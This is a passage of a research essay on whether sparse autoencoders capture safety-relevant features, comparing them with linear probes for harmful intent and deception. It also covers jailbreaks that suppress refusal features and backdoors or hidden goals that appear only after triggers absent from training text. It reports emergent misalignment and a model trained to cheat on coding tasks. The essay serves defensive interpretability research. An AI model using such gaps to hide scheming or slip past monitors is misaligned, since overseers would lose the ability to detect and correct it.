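Frequency also depends on how long a feature stays active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines GPT-4o models that OpenAI fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice, and that then also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Many of the ten SAE entries that most strongly controlled this behaviour were active over long stretches of a document instead of on particular words. The strongest, the "toxic persona" entry, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

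That SAE had 2.1 million entries and used texts of 1,024 tokens. If Anthropic's threshold applied to it, a feature active on one token per relevant text would need to occur in about one text in 2,000, while a feature active on every token would need only one text in 2 million. A persona can therefore be rare among texts and still get an entry without being unusually strong.

### How strong they are

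Studies of safety features rarely report the feature sizes that affect reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues give steering strengths as multiples of an entry's largest observed coefficient, such as 5 times for unsafe code and 20 times for hatred and slurs. Those multiples measure how far steering exceeded the normal range, but not how large the normal coefficients were.

The persona study ranks entries by how much their average coefficient rose after fine-tuning. An average combines size with frequency, so an average of 0.1 could mean a coefficient of 1 on 10% of tokens or a coefficient of 100 on 0.1% of them. Leaving out the second feature would add 100 times as much squared error as leaving out the first.

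Search methods also bias the set of known safety features toward strong ones. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched by writing a relevant prompt and inspecting the entries with the largest coefficients. *SAFER* (2025), which studies models that score other models' answers, keeps the entries whose coefficients differ most between preferred and rejected answers, then has GPT-4o judge whether they concern safety. Both methods are likely to miss weak features.

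A feature's strength is also a poor guide to its importance. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much removing each feature changed the answer. Only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The Los Angeles Lakers feature was in the top five by effect but ranked 70th by strength, and the California feature ranked 97th by strength. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and it is unrelated to safety, but it shows that a model's answer can depend on features that are only modestly active.

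Some safety features may be weakest during jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) suggests that jailbreaks often suppress features that the plain request would activate. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) looks for features that are active when the model refuses a harmful request and suppressed when a jailbreak succeeds. It tests them by setting a feature to zero on refused requests and counting how many refusals turn into compliance. A dictionary can learn such a feature only from text where it is active, so successful jailbreaks are poor training text for it.

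### Reliable signals in the tail

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for the idea that strong activations matter. It scores each token by the inner product of the token's activation with the direction for a labelled concept, such as an object in an image or an emotion in text. Most scores were uninformative. In one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens that did not.

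The few highest scores were much more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues counted a concept as present if any single token scored above a threshold. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, this rule detected concepts better than averaging over tokens, using a summary token, or asking the model directly. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.83 on one image dataset, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, and 0.45 on emotions, compared with 0.35. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold.

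Their explanation involves attention heads that read a concept's direction and write back along the same direction. In a simplified model, they prove that such a head multiplies the gap between any two tokens' scores by more than one. If the scores already have a long upper tail, the gaps between high scores grow fastest.

For SAE entries, the result was weaker. Using the strongest token did about as well as averaging (0.578 against 0.579 on the same image dataset, and 0.389 against 0.386 on emotions). Performance also barely changed with the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty suppresses weak readings and shrinks strong ones, leaving less contrast between them. Shrinkage would apply to SAEs with an L1 penalty but not to JumpReLU or TopK ones. The SAE tests used different models from the main results, CLIP and Gemma instead of Llama, so their scores are not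 directly comparable.

None of the datasets covers deception or any other safety concept. The study also compares tokens within one concept, so it can't show that some concepts have larger coefficients than others. It still matters for the choice of error, because the error determines which of a feature's tokens count most. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 10 on a tenth of its tokens and 1 on the rest. The table gives the share of the feature's gain that comes from the tokens with a coefficient of 10.

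| Error | Background error 1 | Background error 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 92% | 92% |
| Unsquared | 71% | 91% |
| Welsch, c = 2 | 33% | No appreciable gain |

If the strongest tokens are also the most reliable, squared error has an advantage over an error that levels off. Its advantage over unsquared error nearly disappears at the larger background error, which is probably closer to that of a large model.

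### What simple probes find

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations using labelled examples. If a probe detects a concept that an SAE captures poorly, the activations contained the information and the SAE failed to isolate it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with SAEs for detecting harmful intent, using a middle layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on harmful requests, harmless instructions and several jailbreaks, then tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

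They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The probe on the original activations scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE entry could fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 entries fit it but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data.

Smith and colleagues also fitted a probe to the SAE's reconstructions to test whether they still contained the information at all. The score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on new data. The error vector therefore contained part of what distinguishes harmful requests in unfamiliar settings.

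A probe can detect even a small feature almost perfectly. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 coordinates. Suppose the other features have a combined length of 28, spread evenly over all directions. Their standard deviation along any one direction is then about 0.47. A feature of size 2 would stand out by more than four standard deviations, and a probe along it would have an AUROC of about 0.999, but the feature would make up only 0.5% of the activation's squared length. Because the probe is affected only by noise along its own direction, while reconstruction error adds up all directions, a probe can detect a feature almost perfectly even when learning that feature would barely reduce an SAE's reconstruction error.

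Rarity explains some of the failure. The original SAEs were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, but not on real conversations with the model. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap between the best single entry and the probe. It helped the reconstructions less, reducing the loss on new data from 0.048 to 0.039. Adding the harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data and resetting some entries so they could learn something new made no clear difference. If rarity were the whole problem, adding those prompts should have helped, although Smith and colleagues warn that their measurements may be too noisy to show small effects.

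All these SAEs used squared error, so the result shows that squared error does not guarantee a good entry for a safety concept. It doesn't show that another error would do better.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in an online exchange that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might not help, because a classifier that uses a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted a slightly lower score, but that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. He acknowledged that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model. Marks's objection applies less to the test on reconstructions, which did not restrict the probe to a few entries.

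Other comparisons mostly agree. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests deception detection on Gemma-2-27B and reports that SAE coefficients scored level with or slightly below the original activations on most datasets. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. They also cite an exception, an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, in which SAEs had a slight advantage because taking each entry's largest coefficient over the prompt made the classifier more sensitive.

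The pattern also appears outside safety. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, and they did not consistently beat simple baselines. The accompanying post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

### Four combinations of frequency and size

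For most safety features, neither the size nor the frequency is known, so the argument for squared error has to be judged case by case. The examples in the table are guesses about where a feature might belong.

| Case | Possible example | Does the error matter? | Does the training text matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | A hostile persona in a few documents | Yes, squared or tilted error helps | Yes |
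| Rare and ordinary in size | A plan to hide abilities | Hardly | Yes, more than the error |
| Common and weak | A mildly flattering tone in chat | Sometimes, unsquared or robust error can help | Less |
| Present only after a trigger | A backdoor or hidden goal | Not if the trigger is absent | Yes, entirely |

The original argument applies only to rare, strong features, such as B in the earlier example. Even for them, unsquared error gives the same result as squared error once the background error is large, and an error that levels off might give their tokens no weight at all.

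Changing the error barely helps a dictionary find a rare feature of ordinary size, like C in the earlier example. The remedies are a wider dictionary or training text in which the feature is more common. By Anthropic's rule, if the text made a once-in-a-billion concept 100 times as common, a dictionary with 12 million entries in use would be just large enough to find it.

The original argument reverses when the safety feature is common and weak. Suppose the earlier feature A, with a coefficient of 1 on a tenth of tokens, competes for a dictionary entry with a feature of size 5 on 0.5% of tokens. Learning A reduces the average squared error by 0.1, while learning the competitor reduces it by 0.125, so squared error favors the competitor. With unsquared error and a background error of 1, the reductions are 0.041 for A and 0.020 for the competitor, which favors A. At a background error of 15,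 unsquared error favors the competitor again. Unsquared error therefore helps a weak safety feature only on tokens that the SAE otherwise reconstructs well.

If a feature appears only after a trigger and the training text does not contain the trigger, its gain is zero whichever reconstruction error is used. An SAE may still have a useful entry if the trigger activates something the model already represented. That seems to have happened in the persona study. Its SAE was trained only on the base model's activations on pre-training text, but fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened personas that already occurred there. If a trigger activates an entirely new direction, the dictionary would have no such entry. The direction might produce a large error vector, but this would be hard to distinguish from the error on unusual text.

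### What a missed feature costs

The comparisons with probes all start from a concept that someone has already named, whereas Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding unknown concepts. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher does not know which concept answers the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, cruelty in fiction is a familiar idea, but few people would have guessed that it helps explain how bad medical advice affects a chatbot.

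The persona study is good evidence for this view. When its researchers ranked the 2.1 million entries using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that revealed the bad behaviour, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still in the top 100. The toxic persona also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model showed no misalignment in behavioural tests. It was more active too in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test.

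The researchers acknowledge that their study was an easy case in some respects. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it readily and were comparing models before and after a short fine-tuning run. An auditing exercise provided a harder test. Teams had to find an unknown problem in a model, and some used SAEs to trace it to the training data. Marks, who worked on that exercise, later noted that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was also a good baseline. The teams' success is therefore weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appeared.

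How much a missing feature matters differs between these uses. If the concept is known and labelled examples exist, the missing feature matters little, since a probe is easy to train and usually works better. It matters more when nobody has thought of the concept, because there is nothing to train a probe on.

Marks thinks that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from such unanticipated problems. He puts more weight on cases where people know what they are looking for but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model that gives the answer it believes and one that gives the answer its user believes may behave identically on every available example. A probe trained on those examples could not tell the two apart, but separate SAE entries might. Another participant in the exchange doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating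 data as into interpretability.

A strongly tilted objective can produce an entry that merges a rare feature with a common one. This entry would be a poor detector of the rare feature because the common one would constantly trigger false alarms. It could still help with discovery, since someone reading the texts that activate it could notice the rare feature if they looked beyond the strongest examples.
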